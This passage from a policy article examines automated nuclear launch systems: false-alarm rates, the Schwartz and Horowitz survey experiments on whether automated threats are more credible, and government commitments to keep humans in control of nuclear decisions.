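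He preferred mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He also suggested sending submarines to sea with a "Letter of Last Resort", the British practice in which the prime minister leaves sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. Like automated retaliation, the letter relies on a decision made in advance, but a person carries it out, and only after an attack.

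Lowther and McGiffin objected that riding out an attack would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans. An automatic launch wouldn't save those people either, because the incoming warheads would still land. It could save missiles in silos and ensure retaliation, but submarines and a command system able to survive an attack can provide retaliation without a machine that acts on warning.

### How often would an automatic launcher make a mistake?

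A fully automatic system would have no leader to reject an alarm, so it would launch on every false alarm that met its standard. If the United States had used such a system with NORAD's standard for calling threat assessment conferences, it would have launched six times between 1978 and 1980.

Designers would require better evidence than that. They might have the machine launch only when satellites and radars both indicated an attack. Marsh's figures, with the earlier allowance for faults that affect both kinds of sensor, would then imply a mistaken launch about once in 950 years, or a risk of about 0.1 percent a year.

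Marsh's figure is lower than most published estimates of the present danger. It suggests that the best case for automation is that a machine could keep to a strict standard when a frightened president might act on one sensor. But the figure covers only one country and assumes peacetime, with nobody attacking the sensors or planting false data. A government could also get the same benefit by requiring its leaders to wait for both sensors, while still letting them reject an alarm that met the standard.

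### Do automated threats frighten people more?

A government might want an automatic system even if it made accidents more likely, because an enemy might find the threat easier to believe. Leaders have good reason not to carry out a nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate, but a computer would carry it out unless somebody programmed it to hold back. The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window.

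Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three British survey experiments in *Out of the Loop* (2025). Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They read a vague threat and answered questions about it, then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO ignored the warning. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

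The first study had 800 members of the public, and about half read each version. The second had about 1,060 and used milder wording, without the statement that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The third had 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left Putin in control.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
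|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 percent of people who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases but were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for that threat, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

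Automation sometimes made threats more effective, but the results are uneven, and the MPs' answers matter most because MPs are closest to real decisions. Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, but in a real crisis NATO governments might suspect a bluff or a hidden way for Putin to stop the launch. Making the threat explicit had a clearer effect, raising the share who thought nuclear use likely from 35 to 56 percent in the first study.

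Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that governments may be tempted to automate nuclear threats, though this would be "incredibly dangerous". They contrast Perimeter, which was meant to guarantee retaliation, with a system meant to protect a conquest. Automation could add the most credibility in the second case, because few people doubt that a country would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own cities, but many would doubt that Russia would start a nuclear war over Estonia.

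The system in the experiment is also especially vulnerable to false alarms. It would respond to ordinary aircraft and missiles, which are common in a conventional war, and a mistaken radar report could trigger it even if NATO had decided to stay out.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Several governments have promised not to hand nuclear decisions to machines, but the promises cover different things. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint commitment that year in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

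When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. This was the first such understanding between the two countries, and it remains their clearest shared statement on AI and nuclear weapons. It was narrower than the American policy because it covered only the decision, not the information behind it. Russia has made no comparable public commitment.

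US law partly protects human control over nuclear weapons. The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it.

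### What would a human still control?

A government that kept any of these promises could not build the machine that Lowther and McGiffin described. The promises are valuable because such a machine would remove the last check on a false alarm. They are harder to apply to Perimeter. An officer in a bunker who approves a launch after the sensors indicate explosions and the telephones go dead is a human in control, but has very little information.

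A president could be in a similar position. The promises don't set a minimum time for the decision or guarantee that the president will see evidence the software hasn't already sorted and interpreted. If an AI system labels an attack as real and the president has six minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision. But the president may have no way to check the label, and automation bias makes the label easier to accept.

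In his July 2026 speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned that AI's speed could endanger human oversight of nuclear plans as well as decisions. He quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they helped it analyse vast amounts of data. This use is compatible with all the promises if people remain involved in the way the 2022 policy requires.

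Other countries would also struggle to verify a promise of human control. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but a government would be very reluctant to let foreigners examine its nuclear command software, and could change it after they left. The 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia to stop aiming missiles at each other had the same weakness.

A government could make its promise more useful by specifying what information or time the human must have before ordering a launch. It could require readings taken directly from two kinds of sensor, or a fixed period for officers to challenge the software's assessment. Either requirement would take minutes, so a government that insisted on launching before impact would be tempted to waive it during an attack by submarine missiles. Alan Phillips's rule of waiting for a nuclear explosion avoids that problem because it removes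 the deadline for launching.
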